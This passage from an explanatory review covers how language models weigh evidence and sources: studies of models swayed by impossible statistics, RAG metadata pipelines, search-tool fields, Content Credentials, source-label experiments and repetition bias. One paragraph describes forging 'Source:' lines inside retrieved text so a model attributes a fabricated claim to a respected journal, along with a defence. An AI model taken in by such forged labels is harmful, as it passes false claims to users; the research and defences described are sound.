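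Precise numbers may simply have drawn the estimates towards them. To test this explanation, Pradhan and Goley asked the models which source they would rely on most, without requesting an estimate. The models chose the analyst 76% to 100% of the time when the analyst gave impossible statistics, compared with 7% to 36% when the analyst made a bare claim, so they seem to have treated the analyst as credible. OLMo was more easily swayed than the other models, and also chose the analyst 78% of the time when the message contained unsuitable jargon.

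Information about the people involved hardly mattered. Messages that hinted at a conflict of interest or put more emphasis on the senior colleague's standing moved the index by at most 0.03 in any model. The hints were rather subtle, though, such as a remark that the analyst had originally found the company.

The results behind the 74% average differ widely between scenarios. The next table uses a different measure, the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence, which would be 25% if the model weighted them equally. It includes trials in which some of the other sources agreed with the analyst.

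| Model | Customers: method only | Customers: valid | Customers: impossible | Disease: method only | Disease: valid | Disease: impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 60% | 72% | 60% | 74% | 75% | 84% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 66% | 44% | 76% | 84% | 88% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 48% | 43% | 51% | 62% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 62% | 46% | 61% | 69% | 76% |
| Qwen3 32B | 33% | 44% | 40% | 55% | 63% | 65% |
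| OLMo 3.1 32B | 35% | 65% | 51% | 74% | 90% | 95% |

In the customer scenario, the analyst influenced Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 about as much with the impossible interval as with no statistics. In the disease scenario, the analyst influenced all six models more with the implausible correlation than with the valid one. A correlation of 0.97 looks like stronger evidence than 0.71 to a reader who doesn't notice that 0.97 is too high. The results in the advertising scenario were similar to those in the disease scenario.

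The stronger models therefore discounted the most obvious flaw, at least partly. They did worst on flaws that take specialist knowledge to spot, which are also the ones a human reader is most likely to want help with.

### Noticing a flaw without acting on it

A model might give weight to a bad statistic because it can't identify the flaw. To test this, Pradhan and Goley showed each model the analyst's message alone and asked it to review the claim for statistical issues. All six models criticised every claim, including the valid ones, so criticism alone didn't show that a model could tell flawed claims from valid ones. A useful measure is how often the models named the actual flaw.

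The models named the impossible interval 95% to 100% of the time. For the disease correlation, the rate was between 75% and 97% for five models but only 20% for GPT-5.4. Most models could hardly ever name the advertising flaw, with rates from 0% to 23%, so that scenario can't show that models fail to use an ability they have. The disease scenario is the best evidence of that failure, since five models could usually name the problem when they saw the claim alone, yet the same figure increased the analyst's influence when other sources were present.

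The models' written reasoning supports the same conclusion. Pradhan and Goley had another model classify whether the reasoning questioned the impossible statistic and whether it still endorsed the analyst. GPT-5.4's reasoning was not available. The models questioned the statistic in 12% to 29% of trials in the customer scenario and in 6% or fewer in the other scenarios.

The models often endorsed the analyst even after questioning the figure. In the advertising and disease scenarios, the three Claude models did so in 84% to 96% of the cases where they had raised a doubt. In the customer scenario, the rate was 77% for Haiku and 65% for Opus, but only 48% for Sonnet, which also raised doubts most often. In one Sonnet trial, the analyst's estimate was 49% and the others averaged about 82%. Sonnet described the interval as suspicious in its reasoning and wrote, "Something seems off," but its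 final estimate was 52% to 55%, close to the analyst's.

These percentages are approximate. One of the researchers classified 100 samples by hand and agreed only moderately with the automatic classifier on whether a model had questioned the figure. The researcher found 11 doubts that the classifier had missed, and the classifier found eight that the researcher had not.

The two settings are also hard to compare because the models had to look for errors when they saw the claim alone, but had to produce an estimate when they saw four sources. Pradhan and Goley attribute the difference in results to the presence of other sources, but the change of task could explain part of it. Asking for an estimate from the analyst's message alone would help to separate the two explanations.

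Peng and colleagues found a similar gap in older models. When they asked GPT-4o whether a passage was misinformation, it flagged 91% of false passages about single facts it could already recall. But every passage in this test was false, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%. In a separate test, models read one false passage while answering questions they could answer correctly on their own, and they kept their own answer less than 20% of the time. They did better when they also had a correct passage to compare it with. In the workplace chats, the other sources offered competing estimates but nothing that would expose the analyst's error.

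### Evidence from inside the models

Pradhan and Goley looked for an explanation inside Qwen and OLMo, whose internal workings are open to researchers. They used probes, simple classifiers used to detect particular information in the numbers a model computes as it processes text. One set of probes learned to distinguish suitable methods from unsuitable jargon, and another to distinguish valid statistics from impossible ones.

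Each probe was trained on one scenario and tested on another. A probe that works on both probably detects something general, not just a feature of one set of messages. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

With four sources present, the probes for method averaged 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo, while the probes for valid statistics scored only 0.52 and 0.56. When the models processed the analyst's claim alone, the scores for valid statistics were 0.87 and 0.88. So the models represent whether a method sounds appropriate in a way that carries over from one subject to another, but their general signal for impossible numbers largely disappears when several sources are present.

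The scores of 0.87 and 0.88 are less impressive than they look, because Pradhan and Goley counted a probe as successful even if it consistently got the labels backwards, as long as it separated the two groups. Probes trained on the disease correlation tended to label the other flaws backwards, so it is doubtful that the models have a single internal sign for "impossible". The probes may partly have picked up superficial differences, such as extra digits.

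Some of the signal also remains in the four-source setting. In OLMo, a probe trained and tested on the customer scenario still detected the impossible interval almost perfectly. However, the four-source setting lacks a signal that works across subjects.

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Pradhan and Goley also used causal tracing. They scrambled part of the input, then restored the model's original activity one layer at a time to see which parts brought back the original answer. In Qwen, the wording of the analyst's message strongly affected the estimate when the analyst was alone. The traces for valid and impossible statistics were nearly identical.

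In this test, the model had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so the traces don't show what happens when a model reasons at length. But the four models that could run with or without reasoning showed the same weakness either way.

Training may explain the pattern. Published statistics are nearly always consistent with one another, so a model trained on published text may not learn to check them, whereas a description of a method often indicates good work. Pradhan and Goley did not test this explanation directly, but results from versions of OLMo at different stages of its later training fit it. Over these stages, the gap in the index between suitable methods and unsuitable jargon grew from 0.44 to 0.61, while the gap between valid and impossible statistics rose only from 0.02 to 0.06.

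### Do instructions help?

If models can find a flaw but don't look for it, telling them to look might solve the problem. Pradhan and Goley tried three additions to the instructions, again in cases where nobody agreed with the analyst. Asking the models to think carefully and critically had no meaningful effect. Asking them to verify that each source's statistics were consistent reduced the influence of impossible statistics in some models, but for most of these models, the influence of valid statistics fell by about as much. Opus was more selective, with its index falling by 0.24 for impossible statistics and 0.05 for valid ones.

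The third addition was a checklist with instructions for the models to compare the stated precision with the sample size, look for correlations above known limits, check that the method suited the study, and give less weight to any source that failed. The table shows the analyst's index before and after.

| Model | Valid, before | Impossible, before | Valid, with checklist | Impossible, with checklist |
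|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

Pradhan and Goley conclude that the checklist produced general suspicion instead of selective judgement. Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 gave much less weight to impossible statistics, but they also gave less to valid ones. The checklist made Qwen and OLMo give more weight to impossible statistics.

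This conclusion seems a little too pessimistic. The checklist widened the gap between valid and impossible statistics in every model, including from 0.01 to 0.22 in Opus and from 0.10 to 0.28 in GPT-5.4. Valid statistics lost only 0.04 in GPT-5.4, so its response looks more like judgement than general suspicion. In Sonnet, however, valid statistics lost 0.30.

The test also favored the checklist, which covered exactly the kinds of flaw that the messages contained. Somebody who writes instructions for a real system doesn't know which mistakes a fabricator will make, and a fabricated result with an interval of 72–78% would pass the checklist.

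## What are models told about the sources they read?

A model can check the arithmetic on the Velmorin page from the text alone, but it can't judge the publisher unless its input identifies the publisher. Information about a page's source, such as its address, publisher, author and date, is called source metadata. How much of it reaches the model depends on the software that copies the page from the website into the prompt, the full text given to the model.

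### From website to prompt

Suppose the Velmorin page is an article on a medical news site. Dr Marsh's name and the date are at the top, the 40% result is in the middle, and a link leads to the trial's entry in a public registry. A note at the bottom states that the manufacturer paid for the trial.

First, a program called a crawler downloads the page and stores it with its address and the time of the download. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, a guide for developers who use the company's Claude models, warns that the tool may return a saved copy older than the current page. If the news site corrected 40% to 4% this morning, the model may still read 40%. The tool also can't read pages that use JavaScript to build their text in the browser.

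The software then converts the page to plain text, which usually keeps the words and drops the logo, images and layout. Links often lose their addresses, so the words "registered trial" remain but no longer lead anywhere. Many websites also store the author, publisher and date in code that browsers don't display, and a simple converter discards them. Losing the layout does have one benefit, since the students who trusted the American College of Pediatricians partly because of its logo and headings would have seen neither in plain text.

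Next, many systems split the text into passages. OpenAI's *Retrieval* gives a default length of 800 tokens (words or pieces of words), with each passage repeating the last 400 tokens of the one before. Anthropic puts an average web page at about 2,500 tokens, which would make six passages. If the 40% result is about 1,000 tokens into the article, it appears in the second and third passages. Dr Marsh's name appears only in the first and the funding note only in the sixth.

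The search step then ranks the passages by how well they match the question. In OpenAI's example, the best match for "When did we go to the moon?" is a sentence about the first lunar landing in July 1969, which scores 65% for similarity of meaning although it shares no keywords with the question. These scores don't measure reliability. A question about hospital admissions would probably bring up the second and third Velmorin passages, so the model would read the 40% figure twice without seeing who wrote the article or who paid for the trial. A correction published on a separate page might not come up at all.

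Finally, the software inserts the chosen passages into the prompt. In LangChain, a popular open-source framework for building RAG systems, each passage has text and metadata. In the 2024 and 2025 versions, the standard tool for loading web pages records the address, title, description and language, but not the author or date, and LangChain copies this metadata to every passage when it splits the page. The model receives the metadata only if the developer's template includes it. The default template in one widely used function (create_stuff_documents_chain) inserts only the text, while a newer LangChain tutorial puts the metadata in front of each passage.

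### What do the commercial search tools return?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run search tools that developers can connect to a model. OpenAI's guide *Web search* and Anthropic's *Web search tool* describe tools that search the public web, and OpenAI's *File search* describes one that searches files a developer has uploaded. Google calls its service "grounding with Google Search". The table lists the information about sources that each tool returns. The companies often revise their guides, so the last column gives the date of the version described.

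| Tool | Information about the source | Who receives it | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, web search | Address, title, date of last update | Model and developer | 23 November 2026 |
| Anthropic, web fetch | Address, title, time of retrieval | Model and developer | 7 June 2026 |
| OpenAI, web search | Address and title of each cited page; list of all addresses consulted | Developer, who shows the citations to the user | 23 November 2026 |
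| OpenAI, file search | File number and filename of each cited file | Developer | 10 November 2026 |
| OpenAI, direct search of stored files | File number, filename, match score, labels added by the developer | Developer, who can pass it to the model | 25 November 2026 |
| Google, grounding | Address and title of each source | Developer, with the finished answer | 26 June 2026 |

None of the web tools has a separate field for the author, publisher or source of funding. Only Anthropic's web search gives a date for the page itself. This is the date of the last update, so an old article can have a recent date because someone changed a menu. The date can also be missing, since Anthropic's Ruby code library (version of 5 February 2026) treats it as optional.

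The titles vary too. In a sample response published in July by Firebase (2025), Google's platform for app developers, the "titles" are just the domain names aljazeera.com and uefa.com. The addresses lead to a Google server, not directly to the two sites. A user can tell which organisations the answer relied on, but not which articles.

### What the model sees and what the user sees

Citations are for users and don't show what information the model had about a source when it wrote the answer. OpenAI's guide describes the addresses and titles that accompany an answer, but doesn't list the fields the model receives. The model probably gets an address or something equivalent, because it can open pages from the results and search within them. Anthropic states that its system provides Claude with the search results, which suggests that Claude receives the address, title and date, though Anthropic's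 guide doesn't confirm this for each field.

In newer versions of Anthropic's search tool, Claude can write a short program that filters the results before they enter the prompt, to save space. If the program keeps only sentences about hospital admissions, it may remove the funding note even when the search returned the whole article.

The user sees much less of the text than the model does. In Anthropic's web search, a citation shows the address, the title and at most 150 characters of the cited page. The developer receives the rest encrypted, and Anthropic's system can decrypt it for Claude, but the developer can't read it. A developer who wants to know why Claude believed the Velmorin page can open the address, but the page may have changed since Claude read it.

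Anthropic's *Citations* (version of 30 May 2026) explains how developers can supply their own documents with a title and a "context" field for other metadata. Claude receives both but can't cite them. If a developer used the context field to record that Velmorin's manufacturer funded a trial, Claude's answer might change without any citation showing why. Claude cites a passage by writing a pointer to it, which software turns into a quotation. The citation therefore identifies the passage but doesn't show whether Claude considered who wrote it.

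Developers have the most control when they supply the documents themselves. Cohere's *Documents and Citations* (version of 5 September 2026) states that its models receive every field a developer adds, including the field's name, so a field called "funding" would reach the model. Anthropic's *Search results* (version of 9 September 2026) requires only a source, a title and the text. The source can be a web address or any fixed label, such as an article number in a company's own system. This is enough to find the document again, but the model may learn nothing about the author from it.

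OpenAI's file tools let developers attach up to 16 labels to a file, and a sample result includes the author "Wildlife Department". OpenAI's guide describes these labels as a way to filter searches. A developer could use one to exclude a certain department's files, but the model may not see which department wrote the files that remain.

### Choosing sources before the model reads them

Developers can also judge provenance for the model. OpenAI and Anthropic both let them restrict a search to certain websites or block others. One of OpenAI's examples, a search about the diabetes drug semaglutide, blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia and allows only five sites: PubMed, the US trial registry ClinicalTrials.gov, the World Health Organization and two US health agencies.

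Such a list would keep out a fabricated Velmorin page on an unknown website, however well written, but also an accurate report from a small hospital. A document from a listed source can still be wrong. PubMed indexes research papers, including weak and retracted ones, and the organisations that run trials write their own entries on ClinicalTrials.gov.

The alternative is to let the model choose. Another OpenAI example instructs the model to prioritise reliable sources such as peer-reviewed research and health organisations. No field gives the source type, so the model has to work it out from each page's address, title and text.

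### What is almost never supplied

These fields mostly leave out the most useful facts about a source. The address and title don't show how Dr Marsh learned of the Velmorin result, and the text may not mention it. A model might infer it from a phrase such as "our patients", but someone making up the result could use the same phrase.

The tools also don't show whether anyone reviewed the claim. A journal's web address is a clue, but journals also publish letters, editorials and advertisements. Peer reviewers don't usually have the patients' records, so even a "reviewed" field would show only that experts had read the paper and found it acceptable.

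It is hardest to see whether sources share an origin. In Google's sample response, one sentence about the football championship cites both Al Jazeera and UEFA, the tournament's organiser, and the metadata doesn't show whether Al Jazeera took the fact from UEFA. This hardly matters for a football result, but it would for Velmorin, because a copied report adds no evidence to the original.

A model with search tools can look for some of the missing information, much as the fact-checkers did when they read laterally. It could search for Dr Marsh, the news site's owner and the trial's registry entry. But for security reasons, Anthropic's web fetch tool opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, so Claude can't open the registry entry by guessing its address. It has to find the entry through a search or get the address from the user.

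### Who vouches for a label?

When metadata does reach the model, its value depends on who vouches for it. Sometimes only the document's author does, as with Dr Marsh's byline or a page title. If a search tool returns the title "Velmorin trial: peer-reviewed results", this shows only that the page has that title.

A web address is harder to forge. A secure website's certificate shows that the visitor has reached a server authorised to use that domain name, so a stranger can't normally publish at a hospital's address. The address shows that a page is on the hospital's site, but the hospital may not have written it. Universities host personal pages, and newspapers carry readers' comments and sponsored articles.

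Fabricators can also register a domain name similar to a real outlet's. In 2022 the research group EU DisinfoLab exposed Doppelganger, a pro-Russian campaign that had copied the websites of Der Spiegel, The Guardian and other media, using their designs and lookalike addresses. A reader who knew that Der Spiegel's address ends in ".de" could spot a copy ending in ".ltd", but only if the reader saw the address as well as the title and text.

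Suppose 90% of genuine trial reports name a doctor as the author, and so do 60% of fabricated ones. A doctor's byline then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which raises the probability that a report is genuine from 0.5 to 0.6. Suppose also that 30% of genuine reports are on the website of a known research hospital, but only 0.5% of fabricated ones are. An address on such a site then has a likelihood ratio of 60, which raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.98. The address is better evidence because most fabricators can't publish on such a site, even though most genuine reports aren't on one either.

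The search provider vouches for what it observed, such as the address it fetched and the time. These facts are usually reliable but show little about the content. A developer can vouch for more because she may know where the company's files came from, but she can also be careless. Anthropic's sample code for supplying documents uses "This is a trustworthy document." as placeholder text in the context field, which shows that a developer can enter any claim there unchecked.

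Labels can also be forged inside the prompt. Suppose a developer's template writes "Source:" and an address before each passage. A fabricator could end a paragraph with a similar line naming a respected journal and then continue with the false claim. The model receives all of this as one sequence of text, so it may take the second part for a separate passage from the journal. Developers can reduce the risk by removing such lines or by marking the start and end of each passage in a way that outsiders can't predict. (Whether models change their answers in response to a label is a separate question, which researchers test by keeping the text fixed and changing the source.)

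### Content Credentials

A cryptographic signature is the strongest of these guarantees, because it doesn't depend on where a reader finds the document. The main standard is Content Credentials, developed by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft. It works as follows:

1. The publisher's software calculates a hash of the file. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
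2. The software records statements about the file, such as when someone made it, which program they used and whether an AI system generated it.
3. It signs the statements and the hash with a secret key that only the publisher (or the maker of the software) should have. The result is called a manifest, and the software normally stores it inside the file.
4. A reader's software calculates the hash again and compares it with the one in the manifest. It then uses a public key to check the signature, and a certificate to check who owns the key.

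If someone changes a figure from 40% to 60% after signing, the hashes no longer match. If they write a new manifest, they can't sign it as the original publisher without the publisher's secret key. When someone edits a signed file with compatible software, the new manifest can include the old one, so a reader can follow the file's history. Other metadata lacks this kind of information about a document's route, although the history covers only the steps that somebody recorded.

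C2PA designed the system mainly for images, video and audio, but it also works for PDF files. Recent versions of the standard describe how to embed a manifest in plain text using invisible Unicode characters. Text is difficult because people copy parts of it and many programs remove unusual characters. In RAG, software can't use the hash to check a single 800-token passage, because the hash covers the signed text as a whole. A system would have to verify the article before converting and splitting it, then attach the result to every passage. The search tools in the table don't return a field for that result.

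A valid signature shows who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that its contents are true. If Velmorin's manufacturer invented the trial and signed the press release, every check would still succeed. In terms of Bovens and Hartmann's model, the signature helps a reader choose r for the right organisation, but she still has to decide how reliable that organisation is.

The signer is often the company that made the camera or software rather than the file's author. That company can vouch for how the file was made, but not for whether its claims are accurate. Even that assurance can be wrong. In 2025 Nikon revoked its certificates after a photographer showed that the Z6III camera would sign a picture containing an image it hadn't captured.

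A missing signature is very weak evidence against a document, because few web pages have one and ordinary copying can remove it. If signatures became common among established publishers, an unsigned article that claimed to come from one of them would be more suspicious, but an unsigned article from a small clinic would not.

### What a model knows about a source from training

A model can use what it learned about a publisher in training, much as a human reader would use the publisher's reputation, even if the prompt gives only a name or address. Its training text probably included many articles about the New England Journal of Medicine, and some that cite it. But the model has probably learned little about small or new websites, and its information may be out of date if a site has changed owners. Without a name or address in the prompt, the model can't connect the passage with what it learned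 about the publisher.

Ordinary training also separates many claims from their sources, because developers commonly train models on the text of web pages without the addresses. A model can then learn the claim that Velmorin cuts admissions by 40% without learning which site published it. Researchers have tried two main ways to keep claims linked to their sources.

The simpler way is to put the address in front of each document during training. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) added website names such as "en.wikipedia.org" for the first 90% of training and left them out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. The model had to predict the text but not the website name. A model with 1.6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns) performed as well on standard tests as one trained in the usual way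 on 50% more text.

The method was meant to make training more efficient, not to teach models whom to trust. It worked about as well when Gao and colleagues replaced the names with meaningless codes, so the benefit seems to come mainly from showing the model which documents belong together. After training, however, the names affected what the model wrote. Adding Wikipedia's address to a prompt reduced harmful text, and adding "factquizmaster.com", a website that didn't exist, improved answers to common-knowledge questions. The model had learned to respond to what an address suggests, which someone fabricating a source can exploit by choosing a suitable name.

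Later studies found that the benefits depend on the type of metadata and the length of the prompt. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) found that URLs sped up training, but quality scores and topic labels had no clear benefit, and the gains on tests appeared only with longer prompts. Higuchi and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with artificial languages in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* Training with metadata helped when the prompt was long enough for the model to infer the kind of text, but harmed performance when it was too short, so a model that has learned to rely on labels may do worse without them.

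In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) trained models on statements marked with one of two random codes. Statements with the first code agreed with the answers to questions elsewhere in the training text, and statements with the second did not. The models then trained on new statements with the same codes but without any questions. When later tested, they relied more on the new statements that had the first code, although nobody had told them what the codes meant.

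This suggests that a model could learn from ordinary text that some publishers are more reliable than others, if it can tell which publisher wrote what. But the experiment used artificial statements and perfectly consistent codes. Real publishers are right about some subjects and wrong about others, and a model can learn a publisher's record only from claims that other text confirms or contradicts.

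The second method, source-aware training, teaches a model to name the document where it learned a fact. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa and colleagues (2024) attached a unique identifier to each document in a collection of invented biographies, then trained a model to give the right identifier along with its answer. The model learned to do this without becoming much worse at predicting text, but it needed to see each document's facts in several different arrangements.

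Huang and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea on more realistic documents in *CitePretrain*, with models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. Adding identifiers to the documents worked better when combined with generated text that restated each fact and linked it to its source in both directions. The generated text improved citation precision by up to 30%. Results were still improving when this text reached 16 times the length of the original documents, but generating and training on that much text for a collection the size of the web would take a great deal of computation.

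## Do models change their answers when they are told the source?

Suppose the Velmorin page affects an answer more when its label names a research hospital than when the label names an unknown blog. If the page's text is the same in both cases, the label must have caused the difference.

### Swapping the labels on two web pages

Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Do Metadata and Appearance of the Retrieved Webpages Affect LLM's Reasoning*, ran an early experiment of this kind on ten models, including GPT-4-turbo, Llama 3 and Claude 3. Each model read a yes-or-no question and two web pages, one supporting "yes" and the other "no". Some questions came from Wan and colleagues' collection of real controversies. Another 125 were about things that don't exist, such as a dental implant called the DentaHeal 400, so the models were unlikely to favor either answer before reading the pages. For each invented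 question, GPT-4 wrote both pages, each about 500 words long.

Chiang and Lee then dated one page 2020 and the other 2024, asked the models the question, and asked again with the dates swapped. In a separate test they gave one page a Wikipedia address and the other a WordPress address, which usually means a personal blog. The table shows how often two of the models answered "no" to the invented questions. In the date tests in the table, the prompt also included the current date.

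| Label on the "no" page (the "yes" page has the other label) | GPT-4-turbo, short answer | GPT-4-turbo, with explanation | Llama 3 70B, short answer | Llama 3 70B, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 93% | 28% | 99% | 68% |
| 2020 | 20% | 2% | 54% | 15% |
| Wikipedia | 83% | 10% | 94% | 26% |
| WordPress | 74% | 14% | 90% | 30% |

(The rates are lower with explanations partly because the models could then call the evidence inconclusive.)

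The sources had little effect on the models' answers, unlike the dates, which had a very large one. When the models explained their answers, swapping Wikipedia and WordPress had no statistically significant effect on any model. Yet the models rated Wikipedia as more trustworthy when Chiang and Lee asked them directly, and most mentioned both websites in their explanations. The results were similar for CNN and NaturalNews, a website known for false stories.

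Preferring the newer page is partly reasonable. If a page from 2020 reports that a project has not yet succeeded, a page from 2024 could report that it now has. But if the older page reports a success, time alone doesn't explain a newer page's claim that it never happened. Dates are also much easier to fake than web addresses.

Chiang and Lee report much the same pattern for the real controversies, where the pages came from the web, as for the invented ones. This helps answer the possible objection that the invented pages don't read like Wikipedia. The page in favour of the DentaHeal 400 calls it revolutionary in its title, so a careful reader might doubt the Wikipedia label.

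They also tested the effect of appearance by giving models screenshots of the pages instead of text. Claude 3 Haiku answered "no" 79% of the time when the "no" page had a designed layout and the "yes" page was plain, but only 10% of the time when they swapped the layouts. GPT-4o hardly changed. Haiku's explanations didn't mention the layout, but they contained reading errors, such as attributing a sentence to the wrong page. The layout may therefore have affected how well Haiku read the pages rather than how credible it found them. The gap between the two layout conditions shrank from 69 to 26 percentage points when Haiku also received the text.

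### Conflicts between equally plausible facts

A source label may have little effect on an answer if the text already favours one side. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) avoided this by making both sides equally plausible, so that the source was a model's only good reason to choose between them. They tested 13 open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

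The researchers started with 373 fictional people, buildings, products and other entities, and changed one fact about an entity at a time. This gave them 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables. In one pair, both tables describe a small business owner called Sarah Kim and give the same height, education and eye colour, but her date of birth is 15 October 1986 in one and 14 August 1987 in the other. Using tables instead of prose removed differences in writing style.

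The sources were fictional too, so no model could rely on what it had learned about a real organisation. There were four types:

- government agencies, such as the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights
- newspapers with typical American names and invented locations
- people with common first names and surnames
- social media users with random names, such as @AthleticStub3286

The model had to choose answer A or answer B. Schuster and colleagues looked at the probability it gave to each answer, first without sources and then with a source named above each table. Their measure of source preference is the difference:

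P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources).

Suppose a model gives the 1986 date a probability of 0.55 when it sees the two tables without sources. If the probability rises to 0.80 when the 1986 date is attributed to the civil registry and the 1987 date to a social media user, the preference for the registry is 25 percentage points. Subtracting the first probability removes any preference the model already had for the 1986 date. The researchers averaged this measure over all the pairs and showed the tables in both orders, because many models tend to choose the answer in a particular position.

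### Which sources do models favour?

The models generally ranked government above newspapers, and newspapers above people and social media users. Eleven of the 13 favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. Each model was also consistent, so one that favoured government over newspapers and newspapers over people also favoured government over people. The ranking stayed the same when the researchers reworded the instructions or changed the answer labels.

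All 13 models favoured a fact with a named source over one labelled "No source available". But the label may have worked as a warning. When Schuster and colleagues left it out, the preference for facts from institutions weakened, and naming an individual had mixed effects.

Every model also favoured newspapers with a high circulation and social media users with many followers. To check that the models weren't just responding to large numbers, the researchers relabelled the circulation figures as article numbers, and the preference disappeared. Personal characteristics had only weak effects, with most models slightly favouring women, older people and people with academic titles.

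The experiment compared types of source, but not their access to the facts. It is reasonable to believe a civil registry about a date of birth, because keeping such records is its job, but a friend of Sarah Kim's may know her eye colour better than a newspaper does. Schuster and colleagues say there is no perfect ranking of sources that models should follow, since lobbyists can influence institutions, and individuals from marginalised groups are sometimes more credible than the official account. They also mention a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*.

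The models' stated judgements predicted their behaviour poorly. The researchers asked each of the 13 models directly which of two sources was more credible, without any tables, for 15 kinds of comparison, giving 195 results. In 139, the stated preference had the same direction as the model's behaviour but was stronger, and in 38 it was significantly in the opposite direction. Wan and colleagues found a similar gap for passages without sources, so a developer who wants to know how a model treats sources needs to test its answers.

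Forcing the models to choose between two answers could have created preferences they wouldn't otherwise show. Schuster and colleagues therefore added a third option, "Can't be answered", which is the best response to two equally plausible tables with no sources. Most models rarely chose it. Its average probability ranged from 1% or less in all three OLMo models to 59% in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The models still showed consistent source preferences with this option, and 11 of them kept the same ranking.

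### What happens when a source repeats itself?

Repetition overturned these preferences. The researchers attributed one answer to a government agency and the other to a social media user, then increased support for the user's answer in three ways. The table shows how much the average preference changed compared with one table from one user.

| Support for the social media answer | Average change, in percentage points |
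|---|---|
| The same user's table, shown twice | 30.04 |
| Two different users, each with an identical table | 33.90 |
| Two different users, named above one table | 6.17 |

All 13 models favoured the social media answer when two tables supported it, even when both tables came from the same user. When only one table supported it, with two users named above the table, the models still favoured the government's answer.

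The models responded far more to seeing the same text again than to learning that another source agreed. Adding a second copy of the table changed their preference by about 30 points with one user and 28 with two. Adding a second user changed it by about 6 points when the table appeared once and by about 4 when it appeared twice.

Bovens and Hartmann's model of a partly reliable source gives a standard for comparison. Suppose a reader gives the registry a 0.9 probability of being reliable and each social media user a 0.3 probability, and assumes that an unreliable source picks one of the two dates at random. If the registry and one user disagree, the registry's date has a 0.91 probability of being correct. A second table from the same user should leave it at 0.91, because a copy is not independent evidence. A second, independent user should lower it only to 0.85. These values are invented,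 but no such values would justify a large change when the same user repeats the table.

Humans have a similar weakness, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. People rate a statement as more accurate if they have seen it before. Schuster and colleagues cite research in which this effect was stronger than the effect of the source's credibility.

The models also preferred a repeated table with no source to a single table from a named source. Their preference for the repeated table was stronger when neither table had a source, so they were giving the named source some weight, but not enough to outweigh the second copy.

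A RAG system can easily repeat a claim by accident. For example, two overlapping passages both contained the Velmorin page's 40% figure. The experiment used exact copies of whole tables, so partly overlapping passages or reworded articles may have a smaller effect.

Schuster and colleagues told the models to identify the sources behind each answer, assess their credibility and disregard simple repetition. This weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model was the only clear exception. Telling the models to consider credibility, without mentioning repetition, worked slightly less well.

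### Training a model to disregard repetition

The researchers had more success with fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. They used Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models in the study, and started with two identical copies of it. The copy called the teacher stayed fixed, while the other, the student, learned from it:

1. The teacher read a pair of conflicting tables with sources and gave a probability for each answer.
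2. The student read the same pair and was penalised if its probabilities differed from the teacher's. This discouraged it from losing its existing source preferences.
3. The student also read a version in which one of the tables appeared twice. It was penalised if its probabilities differed from those the teacher had given without the repetition.

The penalty for the repeated version counted four times as much as the penalty for the other version. The researchers then trained the student briefly on unrepeated pairs alone, to preserve more of its original preferences. The training examples used only newspapers and people as sources. The test used government agencies and social media users, along with fictional entities that the student hadn't seen, so it could not succeed by memorising particular names.

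The table gives averages over seven training runs. The "after" results also reflect an instruction to consider the sources' credibility, so they don't show the effect of training alone.

| Gemma 3 4B, in percentage points | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for government over no source | 29.6 | 21.5 |
| Effect of repeating the table with no source | 45.9 | 9.55 |
| Preference for government over social media | 3.4 | 9.1 |
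| Effect of repeating the social media table | 33.2 | 7.2 |

Repetition bias fell by 79.2% in the comparison with no source and by 78.3% in the comparison with social media. In the first comparison, the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for government. In the second, its preference for government over social media more than doubled, which may be an improvement but means that the method changed this preference rather than preserving it.

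The effect of repetition that remains after training is large compared with the preference for government over social media. Before training, repetition turned a 3.4-point lead for the government into a deficit of about 30 points. After training, the lead was 9.1 points, and repeating the table once reduced it by 7.2 points. A third or fourth copy might reverse the ranking again, but the experiment didn't test this.

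A good method would also keep the effect of agreement between independent sources. The student learned from its training examples to treat a repeated table as if it had appeared once, but the examples don't seem to have included cases where a second source added evidence, so it is unclear whether the student can tell independent agreement from copying.

The study's findings may not apply to real systems. The models chose between two fixed answers without any reasoning, and a model that reasons first might notice that two tables are identical. The tables were artificial, in English, and equally plausible, whereas real documents often differ in plausibility. All the models were fairly small or old by 2026 standards, and the researchers tested their remedy on only one of the smallest. They point out that deleting the duplicate tables would have been simpler than their remedy in this experiment.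 Removing duplicates is much harder on the web, where copies often have different wording and two similar pages may contain independent reports.

### Human or machine author?

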